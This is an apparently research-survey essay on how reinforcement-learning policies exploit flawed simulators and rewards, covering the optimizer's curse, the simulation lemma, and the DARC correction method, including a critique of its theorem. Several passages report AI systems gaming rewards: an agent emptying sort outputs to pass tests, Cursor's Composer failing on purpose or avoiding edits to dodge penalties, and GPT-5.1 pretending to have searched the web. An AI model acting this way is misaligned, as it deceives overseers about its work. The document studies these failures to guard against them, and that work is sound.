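| Trained with the user trained on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the score by 20 points out of 100, yet people liked the resulting assistant no better than the original. This isn't clearly exploitation, because the role-playing user did not favour the worse assistant. The two trained assistants scored almost the same with it, 88.5 and 88.7, although people preferred the second 57.3% of the time. As in CoinRun, a better policy could have earned just as much training reward, but training happened not to find it.

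Even with the more realistic simulated user, the judges scored the first trained assistant 12 points higher than the original, an improvement that people did not notice in the writing tasks. That part of the gap could come from the judges, and so from a flawed reward, rather than from unrealistic users.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench, a customer-service test, with 451 people, keeping the same agent and automatic check of the outcome. Of the 31 language models they tried as customers, the best scored 76 on a 100-point index of resemblance to real users, on which people scored 92.7. The simulated customers were more cooperative and gave all their information early, and the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. The researchers call this an "easy mode". They were studying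 how to test agents and did not train one on these customers, so the result is a performance gap, like the toll missing from the simulator in the three-route example.

*LOGIGEN* (2026) trains agents with simulated customers on tasks such as bookings and returns. A working database carries out the agent's actions, and the final reward depends on whether the database ends up in the correct state, so the simulated customer is the most likely source of artefacts. The paper's main benchmark is a successor of τ-bench, so its scores don't show whether the agents came to rely on such artefacts or how they would perform with real customers.

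Simulated tools also have artefacts. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) warns that a language model imitating a tool may answer the same request differently at different times, and addresses this by showing the model a record of earlier requests and answers. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), one set of instructions tells the simulating model to make up reasonable results when its reference material contains none, so an agent that looks up a nonexistent booking might receive a plausible answer. A policy could come to rely on either artefact, but their existence doesn't prove that any policy has done so.

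### Flawed tests and rewards

Many reports of cheating by coding agents concern the reward and have little to do with the dynamics. Lehman and colleagues describe an early example involving GenProg, a program that evolved repairs for faulty software. In one experiment, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. GenProg changed the program to always return an empty list, which counted as sorted. The altered program would do the same on any computer.

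Wang and colleagues see a similar weakness when language models train on problems with automatic checks. If the check covers only the final answer, a lucky guess receives the same reward as a sound derivation.

The coding company Cursor has removed the simulated user from part of its training. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company updates its Composer model from real users' reactions, as often as every five hours. In one comparison, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages to the updated model. But the model still learned to exploit flaws in the reward. The training process discarded one type of failed attempt, so the model learned to fail in that way on tasks where it was likely to score badly. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.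 The team noticed the second problem while monitoring the model's behaviour, and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such behaviour is easier to catch with real users, who complain when they don't get what they need, than in a simulator, where cheating raises the model's score.

A flaw of this kind also affected OpenAI's GPT-5.1 after its release. OpenAI, as quoted by Jayjader in an online forum, attributed this to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools. The model learned to use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, and this made up most of its deceptive behaviour in deployment. The behaviour could carry over because the deployed model also had a browser. An unwanted policy that exploits a flawed reward can keep working as it did in training, whereas one that depends on wrong dynamics, such as sliding along walls, usually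 stops working outside the simulator.

Developers can try to predict before release which behaviours will carry over to real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* estimates how often a new model will misbehave once deployed. For types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed at least 1.5-fold, its estimates were better than those from earlier production data in 8 of 11 cases. They were better than estimates from deliberately difficult prompts in all 4 cases compared.

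In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, the Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says that models can sometimes tell that an environment is fake and then try tricks to get a better reward there, but that they behave differently in production. He gives no numbers.

### Which cases become known

These cases do not show how common exploitation is. Lehman and colleagues selected their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and call them a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues chose 26, of which 16 had not been documented before. Until then, people in the field had mostly shared such stories by word of mouth, and often they fixed the bug and carried on. Neither collection counts the training runs in which nothing strange happened, and nobody can count the exploits that went unnoticed.

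The known cases are also likely to be the conspicuous ones. A creature that shoots into the air is hard to miss, as is a perfect score on a difficult problem after a few minutes. In the StarCraft case, agents left the combat area so that the game's own AI would fight for them. Their rewards rose steadily, and the researchers thought training was going well until they looked at what the agents were doing. A robot that walks slightly faster because the simulated friction is slightly wrong would look normal even to someone watching it, and only a test outside the simulator could reveal the difference.

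## Why does training find the flaws, and how much can they distort the score?

Training in a simulator keeps the policies with the highest simulated scores. A policy can score highly because it is good or because the simulator is wrong in its favour, and the score alone does not show which.

### The highest score is usually too high

Suppose several policies are equally good, each with a true expected return of 0, and the simulator scores each one with an independent random error. The errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the simulator is right on average. The policy with the highest score is simply the one with the luckiest error. With three policies, the highest score is too high by 0.85 on average, in an example by James Smith and Robert Winkler that the online entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes. The excess grows with the number of policies:

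| Policies compared | Average excess of the highest score |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The excess doubles if the errors double. It shrinks when the policies' true values are further apart, because luck then has less influence on which policy scores highest. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this pattern in a correction to their paper *The Optimizer's Curse*, after finding that they had miscalculated the size of the excess.

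Here only the score is wrong, because all the policies are equally good. Selection can also favor a worse policy when the simulator is less accurate about the worse policies. Suppose one policy has a true return of 0.5, which the simulator estimates exactly, and the others have a true return of 0 and the same random errors as before. With one other policy, the chance that the better policy is outscored is 31%. With ten it is 97.5%, and with a hundred it is almost certain. A more thorough search using the same simulator can therefore produce a worse policy.

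The simulator's errors on different policies are not independent, because every policy that crosses the bridge shares the bridge's error, and two networks with nearly identical parameters usually behave alike. A training run that tries a million policies therefore has far fewer than a million separate chances of an error that raises the score. But training doesn't pick policies at random. Each update moves towards whatever scored well, which can favour policies the simulator overrates. In the three-route example, the simulator overrates the initial policy by about 2.7 points and the final one by 8.

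### Simulation optimisation bias

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, apply this reasoning to robots. They assume that the designer doesn't know the real masses, friction coefficients and delays, but can describe them with a probability distribution. Each draw from it, written ξ, gives a slightly different simulator. The true value J(π) of a policy is its average return over the whole distribution. Training can use only n draws, so it maximises an estimate:

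Ĵₙ(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ J(π, ξᵢ)

The simulation optimisation bias is the amount by which the best estimated score exceeds the best true value, on average over possible draws:

bias = E[max Ĵₙ(π)] − max J(π)

The bias can't be negative, because the highest score in any set of draws is at least as high as the score of the truly best policy. That policy's score equals its true value on average. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) describes the same bias in data-driven optimisation generally and relates it to overfitting in machine learning.

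A second quantity, the optimality gap, measures what the designer loses. It is the true value of the best policy minus that of the chosen one.

For example, suppose the bridge's chance of holding is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. The bridge's true value is 5, halfway between 9 and 1, so the best policy is to take the gravel for 8.5. A traveller who trains in one randomly drawn simulator takes the bridge half the time. The average best score is ½ × 9 + ½ × 8.5 = 8.75, so the bias is 0.25. The optimality gap is 3.5 when the traveller takes the bridge and 0 otherwise, or 1.75 on average. With two or three draws, the traveller takes the bridge only if it looks safe in all of them.

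| Simulators drawn | Chance of choosing the bridge | Bias | Average optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.0625 | 0.4375 |

The bias is much smaller than the gap here, so a small bias doesn't imply a small loss. The bias and the gap add up to the average amount by which the simulators overestimate the chosen policy's score, which is 2 points with one draw.

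Nobody can compute either quantity exactly for a real robot, so Muratore and colleagues estimate an upper limit on the gap. Their algorithm trains a candidate policy on one set of simulators and several reference policies on fresh sets. It then compares the candidate with each reference in the simulators on which that reference trained, so the difference in returns tends to overstate the gap. The algorithm resamples these differences to calculate an approximate upper confidence limit. If the limit is above a chosen threshold, the algorithm starts again with more simulators. This takes a lot of computation, because every round repeats the whole training process several times. A badly trained reference policy can also make the gap look too small.

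The researchers tested the method on two machines, one that tilts a plate with motors to keep a ball at its centre and one that moves a cart to balance a pole. Policies trained in a single simulator with the manufacturer's parameter values solved both tasks in simulation. On the real machines, where each policy had 40 trials with the ball and 10 with the pole, they failed in all but 2 of the ball trials and in every pole trial. Most policies trained on varied simulators succeeded, including those from an older method that does not estimate the gap. The experiment is therefore better evidence for varying the simulator than for estimating the gap.

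It is also weak evidence of exploitation, because a policy can fail from an error in the simulator without having gained from that error. Muratore and colleagues, for example, suspect that the ball policy failed because of friction, and that wear on a plastic gear, which the simulator left out, made the pole harder to balance.

The estimate also assumes that the distribution of simulators covers the real machine, which the researchers acknowledge nobody can guarantee. If the bridge's chance of holding were between 0.86 and 0.95 in every simulator, the candidate and all the references would take the bridge. The estimated gap would be zero, but the traveller would still lose 7.5 points in deployment. Drawing more simulators would not help, because it reduces only errors that vary between simulators, and all of them share this one.

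### Small errors add up over a long task

The bridge example involves a large error in a single decision, but a tiny error repeated over many steps can do comparable damage. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for every step on which it is upright, with a discount factor of 0.99. In the simulator it never falls, so its return is 100. In reality it falls with probability 0.01 at each step and earns nothing afterwards, so its expected return is about 50.

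The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits how far such errors can go. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove the sharpest possible version. It assumes that the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the simulated and real next-state distributions, over all states and actions. Let h = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that count. It is also the largest possible return. Then, for every policy π,

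|J_sim(π) − J_dep(π)| ≤ h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

The proof tracks the overlap between the two environments, which is the probability they both assign to the same states. Both start in the same state, so the overlap starts at 1. At least a fraction 1 − δ of it remains after each step, so it is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ after t steps. Only the probability outside the overlap can make the expected rewards differ, by at most 1 per unit of probability at each step. Adding up the discounted differences gives the bound.

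Earlier proofs effectively added a new error of δ at every step, which gives a bound of h(h − 1)δ. With δ = 0.01, that amounts to misplacing 200% of the probability after 200 steps, although there is only 100% to misplace. The difference between the two bounds is small for short horizons and enormous for long ones:

| Effective horizon h | Older bound, δ = 0.01 | Tight bound, δ = 0.01 | Tight bound as a share of the largest return |
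|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 8% |
| 100 | 99 | 49.7 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 | 91% |

The example of the robot that never falls in the simulator reaches the tight bound. Lobel and Parr use a pair of environments like this to prove that no smaller bound is possible. They interpret the error as extra discounting, since a 1% chance of falling permanently has the same effect on the return as a 1% chance that the episode ends.

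The lemma compares one policy in two environments. The bound on the loss from choosing the wrong policy is twice as large, because the simulator may overrate the chosen policy and underrate the best one. With δ = 0.01, the loss is at most about 1.7 out of 10 at the shorter horizon. At h = 100, the bound is 99.5 out of 100, which guarantees almost nothing.

The damage may be far smaller than these limits, as on the gravel path. But there is good evidence that prediction errors grow in learned simulators. Singh compared networks that simulate a four-legged robot. Networks trained to predict a single step did so more accurately than networks trained on their own eight-step predictions, but after 100 steps their errors were 2.6 times as large. Singh also removed 30% of the weights from some of the networks. When predicting one step ahead, these networks kept 90% of their advantage over a forecast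 that nothing changes. After 100 steps they kept 39%, and after 368 steps they did worse than that forecast.

Short horizons seem to help in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a planner that uses a learned model to choose its next action, then observes what happened and plans again. When the planner had to swing a two-link pendulum upright, the predicted and actual returns stayed close. The paper suggests this is because the prediction horizon is short and constant replanning gives errors little time to build up. This is only one task, and the model may still have ranked a better policy too low. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses Lobel and Parr's bound to calculate how long a horizon is safe for a given error.

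### Why average accuracy is not enough

The lemma requires a limit on the error in every state and after every action. Developers usually measure the average error on recorded data, and a limit on that average is a much weaker condition. Suppose a simulator's designer has records of 1,000 journeys, 990 by road and 10 over the bridge. The simulator is exactly right about the road and has its usual error of 0.8 on the bridge, so its average error on the recorded journeys is 0.008. After training, every journey crosses the bridge, so the average error is 0.8, a hundred times as large, although the simulator has not changed.

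*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* argues against the usual way of fitting simulators because a model that is 99% accurate on average may be wrong about one crucial transition, and a policy can learn to reach that transition repeatedly. The paper proposes training the simulator against a policy that looks for errors in the simulator.

According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a fixed learned simulator fails most often in the states that a policy visits after it changes. Another survey, *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), warns that a visually convincing simulator may still rank policies wrongly, and recommends testing simulators with policies optimised against them. *WoVR* (2026), which trains robot policies inside a video model, describes how early errors can compound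 over a long simulated episode and end in a false success, which training then rewards.

Singh's audit provides the most direct evidence. Three of Singh's simulators predicted held-out recordings accurately, but policies trained in them fell in every episode when Singh tested them in a separate physics model. These policies had simulated returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79. A policy trained in a simulator that other researchers had released had a simulated return of 2.07, yet it fell in 10% of episodes. The states and commands of the failed policies lay 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of a working policy. With no falls in the simulators' training data, at most 0.2% of simulated episodes ended in a fall.

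Making a simulator more accurate did not reliably improve the policies either. Singh briefly trained 18 copies of the released simulator on data from the physics model. All 18 became better at predicting one and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them, including the three with the lowest eight-step error, produced policies that mostly failed to walk. The reason is unclear and may not be exploitation. Policy training in these simulators includes a penalty for uncertainty, and the extra training may have increased that penalty enough to discourage walking. The experiments were also limited to one kind of robot and short policy training, and none used hardware.

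### Do more capable learners exploit more?

If training finds flaws by searching, a better searcher should find more of them. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic test of this. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin and playing the video game Riverraid. They varied network size and, in some tasks, training length, action precision or observation quality.

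In five of the nine cases, the more capable agents did worse by the true reward, and in four of those the decline was sudden. One traffic task rewarded high average speed when the real aim was short journeys. Small networks let a car merge onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, so the motorway traffic kept moving quickly but the stopped car's passengers never arrived. Extrapolating from the small networks would not have predicted this change in behaviour.

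Pan and colleagues varied the rewards but not the dynamics, so their results bear only indirectly on simulator exploitation. They did find one bug in the dynamics. Some Riverraid agents, rewarded for surviving without shooting, found a way to stop the plane at the start of the level while the game kept running. In that task, larger networks generally earned more true reward as well.

Studies from 2025 and 2026, mostly on language models, disagree about whether larger models cheat more. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) supports the idea of a threshold. On its coding tasks, a model with 1.5 billion parameters ended training with a cheating rate of 0.08, while models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from three families, reached 0.45 to 0.50. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found less cheating in larger models, but its 32-billion-parameter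 model still had a rate of 11.9% under the most favourable combination of reward and training data.

Tests of finished coding models don't support a simple rule either. *SpecBench* (2026) compares how a model's program does on visible and hidden tests. Weak and strong models both passed nearly all the visible tests. Every model did worse on the hidden tests, but the strong models lost less. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant trend over time. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, cheating declined as capability rose, while OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 cheated at a higher rate on problems with ambiguous instructions. There were only nine such problems, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

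Capability may help a model both to cheat and to succeed without cheating, which would explain most of these results. A correct program passes the visible tests, so a model that can write one gains nothing by exploiting them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on text games and found that most cheated more as the tasks got harder. But in the traffic task, merging properly earned less reward than blocking the slip road, however skilfully the agent merged. If the same holds for flawed dynamics, greater capability is most dangerous when exploiting an artefact earns more reward than any legitimate policy can, as it does on the bridge.

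## How can "does not exploit the simulator" be written as a constraint on dynamics?

The bridge has the highest score in the simulator, so a better learning algorithm can't keep the traveller off it. Eysenbach and colleagues' method, DARC (Domain Adaptation with Rewards from Classifiers), instead adds a correction to the reward that penalises transitions that are likely in the simulator but unlikely in deployment. This amounts to ordinary training restricted to policies that make little use of the differences between the two environments.

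### Deriving the correction

A trajectory τ is the whole sequence of states and actions in an episode. In the simulator, a policy π produces each trajectory with probability

q(τ) = p(s₁) Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) p_sim(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The derivation compares q with a second distribution, which represents what the designer wants. Eysenbach and colleagues take its form from a branch of reinforcement learning that treats control as statistical inference. The desired probability of a trajectory grows exponentially with its return, and it also depends on how likely the trajectory is under the dynamics of deployment:

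p(τ) = (1/Z) p(s₁) Πₜ p_dep(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) exp(Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ))

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Training should bring q as close to p as possible, which means minimising KL(q ‖ p), the average of ln q(τ) − ln p(τ) over simulated trajectories. The starting probabilities cancel and the products turn into sums:

KL(q ‖ p) = E_sim[Σₜ (ln π + ln p_sim − ln p_dep − r)] + ln Z

Here E_sim is the average over episodes in the simulator. Since ln Z doesn't depend on the policy, minimising the divergence is the same as maximising

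E_sim[Σₜ (r + Δr − ln π)], where Δr = ln p_dep(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) − ln p_sim(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The average of −ln π is the policy's entropy, which measures how random its choices are. Many learning algorithms already add entropy to the reward to encourage exploration, so Δr is the only new term. Δr is zero for a transition that is equally likely in both environments, negative for one that is more likely in the simulator, and positive for one that is more likely in deployment.

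The average correction can never be positive, however. The simulator draws each next state s′ from p_sim, so after a given state and action the average is

Σ p_sim(s′ | s, a) ln(p_dep(s′ | s, a) / p_sim(s′ | s, a)) = −KL(p_sim ‖ p_dep)

Over an episode, the corrections therefore add up to an expected penalty of

D(π) = E_sim[Σₜ KL(p_sim(· | sₜ, aₜ) ‖ p_dep(· | sₜ, aₜ))]

D(π) is also the KL divergence between the trajectories that π produces in the simulator and those it produces in deployment, because the policy's action probabilities cancel. A mismatch adds to D(π) only if the policy encounters it. The simulation lemma, by contrast, requires a bound on the error for every state and action.

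### A budget for divergence

DARC maximises J_sim(π) + H(π) − D(π), where H(π) is the total expected entropy. Eysenbach and colleagues show that this is equivalent to maximising J_sim(π) + H(π) among the policies in a "no exploit" set:

Π_ε = {π : D(π) ≤ ε}

To see why, let ε be the divergence of the policy that DARC finds. Suppose another policy in the set had a higher value of J_sim + H. Its divergence would be at most ε, so its value would still be higher after the penalty, and DARC would have found that policy instead.

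In this version, training determines ε, and ε changes if the rewards change. The designer can instead fix a budget and adjust the penalty's weight until the policy meets it. Eysenbach and colleagues leave adjusting the weight to future work. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Dynamics-Aware Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) multiplies the penalty by a weight β in a related method that learns skills without a task reward. DARC corresponds to β = 1, and the paper's experiments use β = 10.

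Whether a policy belongs to Π_ε depends only on how much it uses transitions whose probabilities differ between the two environments. Unlike the definition of exploitation as a reversed ranking, this criterion does not involve rewards. The set therefore excludes policies that rely on harmless mismatches as well as those that rely on harmful ones.

### The three routes with corrected scores

When the bridge holds, the correction is ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20. When it collapses, the correction is +2.20. The average correction in the simulator is −1.76, the negative of the bridge's KL divergence. The gravel has the same average correction.

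| Route | J_sim | Average correction | Corrected score | J_dep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Bridge | 9 | −1.76 | 7.24 | 1 |
| Gravel | 8.5 | −1.76 | 6.74 | 8.5 |

Without the entropy term, the traveller now takes the road if β is above about 0.57, and gets 8 in deployment instead of 1. With a lower β, the traveller takes the bridge. The gravel would have been better still, but no penalty weight can lead to it, because the bridge and the gravel always receive the same penalty and the bridge stays half a point ahead.

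A corrected score is not an estimate of the return in deployment. The bridge's corrected score is 7.24, but its actual return is 1. Importance weighting would give the correct return by multiplying each reward by p_dep/p_sim, which makes a successful crossing worth the 10/9 points described earlier. But over a long task these ratios multiply, and a few episodes with very large weights can dominate the average. Eysenbach and colleagues chose logarithms because importance weights are often numerically unstable, and the weights performed poorly in their experiments.

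The entropy term makes the result worse. For a single decision, the policy that maximises score plus entropy chooses each route with probability proportional to the exponential of its score.

| Training | Road | Bridge | Gravel | Return in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the correction | 18.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% | 4.61 |
| With the correction | 57.1% | 26.7% | 16.2% | 6.21 |

The corrected policy still crosses the bridge more than a quarter of the time and does only slightly better than picking a route at random, which returns about 5.8. Entropy explains only part of this, because a traveller trained with the same entropy term and the real odds would get 8.31.

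The penalty's effect also depends on the scale of the rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning without an entropy term, multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which policy is best. Here it raises the corrected scores to 88.24 for the bridge, 83.24 for the gravel and 80 for the road, so the bridge again scores highest. Even with the entropy term, the traveller would cross it 99% of the time. Multiplying the rewards by 1.8 is enough to put the bridge first.

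In the desired distribution p(τ), one point of reward counts as much as one nat of log-probability, so a designer who measures a robot's progress in centimetres instead of metres makes the penalty a hundred times weaker relative to the reward. A larger β can compensate, but the designer has to know how large. A fixed budget avoids part of this problem because the scale of the rewards does not affect which policies satisfy D(π) ≤ ε.

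### Estimating the correction with two classifiers

Nobody knows the real transition probabilities, and many simulators don't provide theirs. DARC needs only the ratio between them, which it estimates with two neural network classifiers. Each predicts whether a recorded transition came from deployment or from the simulator, much like the observer in Tulsiani's guessing game. One classifier receives the state, the action and the next state, while the other receives only the state and the action.

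By Bayes' rule, the odds are related by

P(dep | s, a, s′) / P(sim | s, a, s′) = [p_dep(s′ | s, a) / p_sim(s′ | s, a)] × [P(dep | s, a) / P(sim | s, a)]

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

Δr = ln(odds of deployment given s, a, s′) − ln(odds of deployment given s, a)

Suppose the records contain 1,000 simulated crossings, in 900 of which the bridge held, and 100 real crossings, in 10 of which it held. The first classifier estimates the odds that a crossing came from deployment given that the bridge held, which are 10 to 900, or 1/90. The second estimates the odds given only that someone crossed, which are 100 to 1,000, or 1/10. The correction is ln(1/90) − ln(1/10) = ln(1/9) = −2.20, as before. With the first classifier alone it would have been −4.50, and about half of that would reflect only the smaller number of real crossings. When Eysenbach and colleagues removed the second classifier,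 a simulated robot arm performed considerably worse.

The classifiers must also take the action as an input. An older method, Mutual Alignment Transfer Learning (MATL), modifies rewards with a classifier that does not. Eysenbach and colleagues compared it with DARC in a grid world where the effects of "up" and "down" in one square were swapped between the simulator and deployment. They collected the data with random actions, so the robot moved up equally often in both environments, and the records looked the same without the action. DARC succeeded in 80% of trials and MATL in none.

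The full algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy in the simulator and store the transitions.
2. Less often, typically for one step in every ten, run it in deployment and store those transitions separately.
3. Update both classifiers on samples from the two stores.
4. Add the estimated Δr to the reward of each simulated transition.
5. Update the policy on the simulated transitions with their corrected rewards.

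The deployment data train only the classifiers. Because these data are so scarce, the classifiers can overfit, so Eysenbach and colleagues add random noise to the inputs. Too little or too much noise hurts the results. They also begin training with 100,000 or 200,000 uncorrected steps, which they found slightly more stable.

A classifier is easier to learn than a dynamics model because it outputs one probability instead of a whole next state. The method can also cover differences in appearance. If a state consists of a physical situation and a camera image of it, Δr splits into a term for the image and a term for the physics.

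However, somebody has to run partly trained policies in deployment, which may be expensive or dangerous. The records also limit how accurate the estimates can be. If nobody has crossed the real bridge, the classifiers can only extrapolate from other transitions.

### Transitions that exist in only one environment

DARC assumes that every transition possible in deployment is also possible in the simulator:

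p_dep(s′ | s, a) > 0 implies p_sim(s′ | s, a) > 0

Otherwise, the best policy might rely on something it could never practise. If a fourth route had a gate that was open in reality but always locked in the simulator, training could not reveal that the route was good.

The reverse need not hold, so the simulator may allow transitions that are impossible in deployment. For these, ln p_dep is minus infinity, so a policy with any chance of making one has infinite divergence and exceeds every budget. The missing barrier in the grid world described earlier is an example. In practice the classifiers produce a large penalty there instead of an infinite one, and the corrected policy walks around where the barrier would be.

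A danger that the simulator omits also violates the condition. Suppose the simulated bridge never collapses, while the real one collapses half the time. The divergence is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so the bridge's corrected score is 10 − 0.69 = 9.31 and it ranks first, although its real return is 5. The divergence is small because KL(p_sim ‖ p_dep) averages only over outcomes that the simulator produces, which never include a collapse.

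Eysenbach and colleagues consider the method's main limitation to be that it needs a simulator with randomness. If a robot's stride were exactly 50 centimetres in the simulator and exactly 51 in reality, every simulated step would be impossible in deployment and the divergence would be infinite, even if the extra centimetre made no difference to the task. They suggest adding noise to the simulator or combining several simulators.

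### How much return can a policy in the set lose?

A small D(π) limits the difference between J_sim(π) and J_dep(π). Let R_max be the largest absolute return of any trajectory, and write q_sim and q_dep for the probabilities of trajectories under π in the two environments. Then

|J_sim(π) − J_dep(π)| = |Σ (q_sim(τ) − q_dep(τ)) R(τ)|
≤ R_max × Σ |q_sim(τ) − q_dep(τ)|
= 2 R_max × TV(q_sim, q_dep)
≤ 2 R_max √(D(π)/2)
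≤ 2 R_max √(ε/2)

The sums run over all trajectories. The third line uses the definition of total variation distance, and the fourth uses Pinsker's inequality. Eysenbach and colleagues include the entropy term in the return, but their argument is otherwise the same. When returns can't be negative, as in the three-route example, the bound could be half as large.

The bound leads to a guarantee for the trained policy. Let π_D be the policy with the highest J_sim in Π_ε, let π* be the best policy in deployment, and assume that π* also belongs to Π_ε. Then

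J_dep(π_D) ≥ J_sim(π_D) − 2 R_max √(ε/2)
≥ J_sim(π*) − 2 R_max √(ε/2)
≥ J_dep(π*) − 4 R_max √(ε/2)

The first and last steps apply the return-gap bound to π_D and π*. The middle step holds because π_D has the highest simulated return in the set. The trained policy's real return is therefore at most 4 R_max √(ε/2) below that of the best policy in the set.

The square root makes this guarantee weak unless ε is tiny. In the three-route example R_max is 10, so limiting the loss to 1 point requires a budget of 0.00125 nats. The traveller could then take the bridge or the gravel on at most 7 journeys in 10,000. With a budget of 0.755 nats, the divergence of the corrected policy in the table above, the guarantee allows a loss of 24.6 points even without counting entropy in R_max. That is more than twice the largest possible return.

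### A gap in the proof

The argument needs π* to be in the set, but the published theorem assumes something else. Its Assumption 1 requires only that the best deployment policy has similar returns in the two environments:

|J_sim(π*) − J_dep(π*)| ≤ 2 R_max √(ε/2)

Eysenbach and colleagues call this assumption lightweight and begin their proof by stating that it places π* in the no-exploit set. That doesn't follow, because the return-gap bound shows only that policies in the set have similar returns in both environments, not that every policy with similar returns is in the set.

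The gravel route is a counterexample. It is the best route in deployment and returns exactly 8.5 in both environments, so it satisfies Assumption 1 for any ε. But its divergence is 1.76 nats, so a policy that always takes it is outside the set for any budget below that.

The theorem's conclusion fails as well as its proof. With a fixed budget of ε = 0.0001 and no entropy term, the traveller may take the bridge or the gravel with a total probability of at most 0.0001/1.76, or about 0.00006. The policy with the highest simulated return puts all of this probability on the bridge and otherwise takes the road, so its return in deployment is almost exactly 8. This is a loss of 0.50 compared with the gravel, but the theorem limits the loss to 4 × 10 × √0.00005 = 0.28.

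For budgets above about 0.0003, the limit is loose enough to hold in this example anyway. DARC uses a penalty and an entropy term instead of a fixed budget, but the limit for that version also fails under a more extreme mismatch. Suppose the bridge holds, and the gravel slides left, in all but one in a billion simulated journeys, and in only one in a billion real ones. The penalty then almost always keeps the traveller on the road. The loss, including entropy, is 0.97, while the theorem's limit is about 0.04.

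The simplest repair is to assume what the proof uses:

D(π*) ≤ ε

The best deployment policy must then produce similar trajectories in both environments, not just similar returns. The theorem is correct under this assumption, but its guarantee is weak for the traveller. A budget that admits the gravel must be at least 1.76 nats, which also admits always taking the bridge. Without the entropy term, the traveller would always take the bridge and lose 7.5 points, and the theorem would allow a loss of 37.5.

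The same proof works for any policy in Π_ε, so without any assumption about π*, it shows that π_D loses at most 4 R_max √(ε/2) compared with the best policy in that set. With a budget of 0.0001, the bound guarantees that the traveller does at most 0.28 worse than the road, and the actual loss is about 0.0004. The theorem is useful when some good policy relies almost entirely on transitions that the simulator gets right. If the gravel path did not exist, the road would be that policy.

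### How later papers state the assumption

Liu and colleagues assume directly that the KL divergence between the best deployment policy's trajectory distributions in the two environments is at most ε/β. This is the repaired assumption, adapted to their weighted penalty. They call this requirement mild, which is reasonable only if the best policy relies little on the mismatched parts of the simulator.

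In *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe Assumption 1 as requiring π* to be in the no-exploit set, although the original states it in terms of returns. They call the requirement stringent and point out that it may fail when the dynamics differ a lot.

Guo and colleagues also derive a bound for the case where π* lies outside the set. It is the sum of three terms: one that grows with the divergence of π*, one that depends on how much π* and the trained policy differ in their choices, and the same 2 R_max √(ε/2) as before. They note that there is no simple limit on the first two. For the gravel, the first term alone is 18.7 points. The bound shows where the original guarantee depends on π* being in the set, but it does not restore that guarantee.

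### Experiments

Eysenbach and colleagues tested DARC on four control tasks with simulated robots. Three of the tasks used a jointed arm, a two-legged runner called the half cheetah and a four-legged "ant". Each robot worked normally in the simulator, but one of its joints did not respond in deployment. The researchers chose the joint whose failure did the most damage to a policy trained on the intact robot, compared with one trained on the broken robot. In the fourth task, the half cheetah earned reward for running in either direction. Running backwards was easier to learn, but in deployment a wall stood about three metres behind the robot.

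Policies trained in the simulator without correction did much worse in deployment than policies trained in deployment. On three of the four tasks, DARC matched or exceeded the performance that policies trained in deployment eventually reached, and it used 5 to 10 times less deployment experience. DARC also worked on the task with the wall, even though that task violates the condition on possible transitions, because a robot can bounce off the wall only in deployment.

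Simpler methods sometimes did as well as DARC. On the arm and the broken half cheetah, continuing to train the policy from the simulator in deployment worked about as well. On the arm, training only in deployment also worked well when the algorithm made ten times as many updates per step. DARC had a clearer advantage on the ant, whose state has 111 dimensions. Methods that learn a model of the dynamics did poorly on that task.

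An experiment on the arm gives the most direct evidence about exploitation. For the first 100,000 steps, Eysenbach and colleagues recorded the correction but did not add it to the reward. The correction fell steadily, which suggests that the policy was increasingly using the joint that would not work in deployment. The return in deployment began to improve only after they added the correction to the reward. The correction also rose again, and was close to zero after about a million steps. Part of the initial fall might come from the classifiers learning to tell the environments apart, but this would not explain the later rise.

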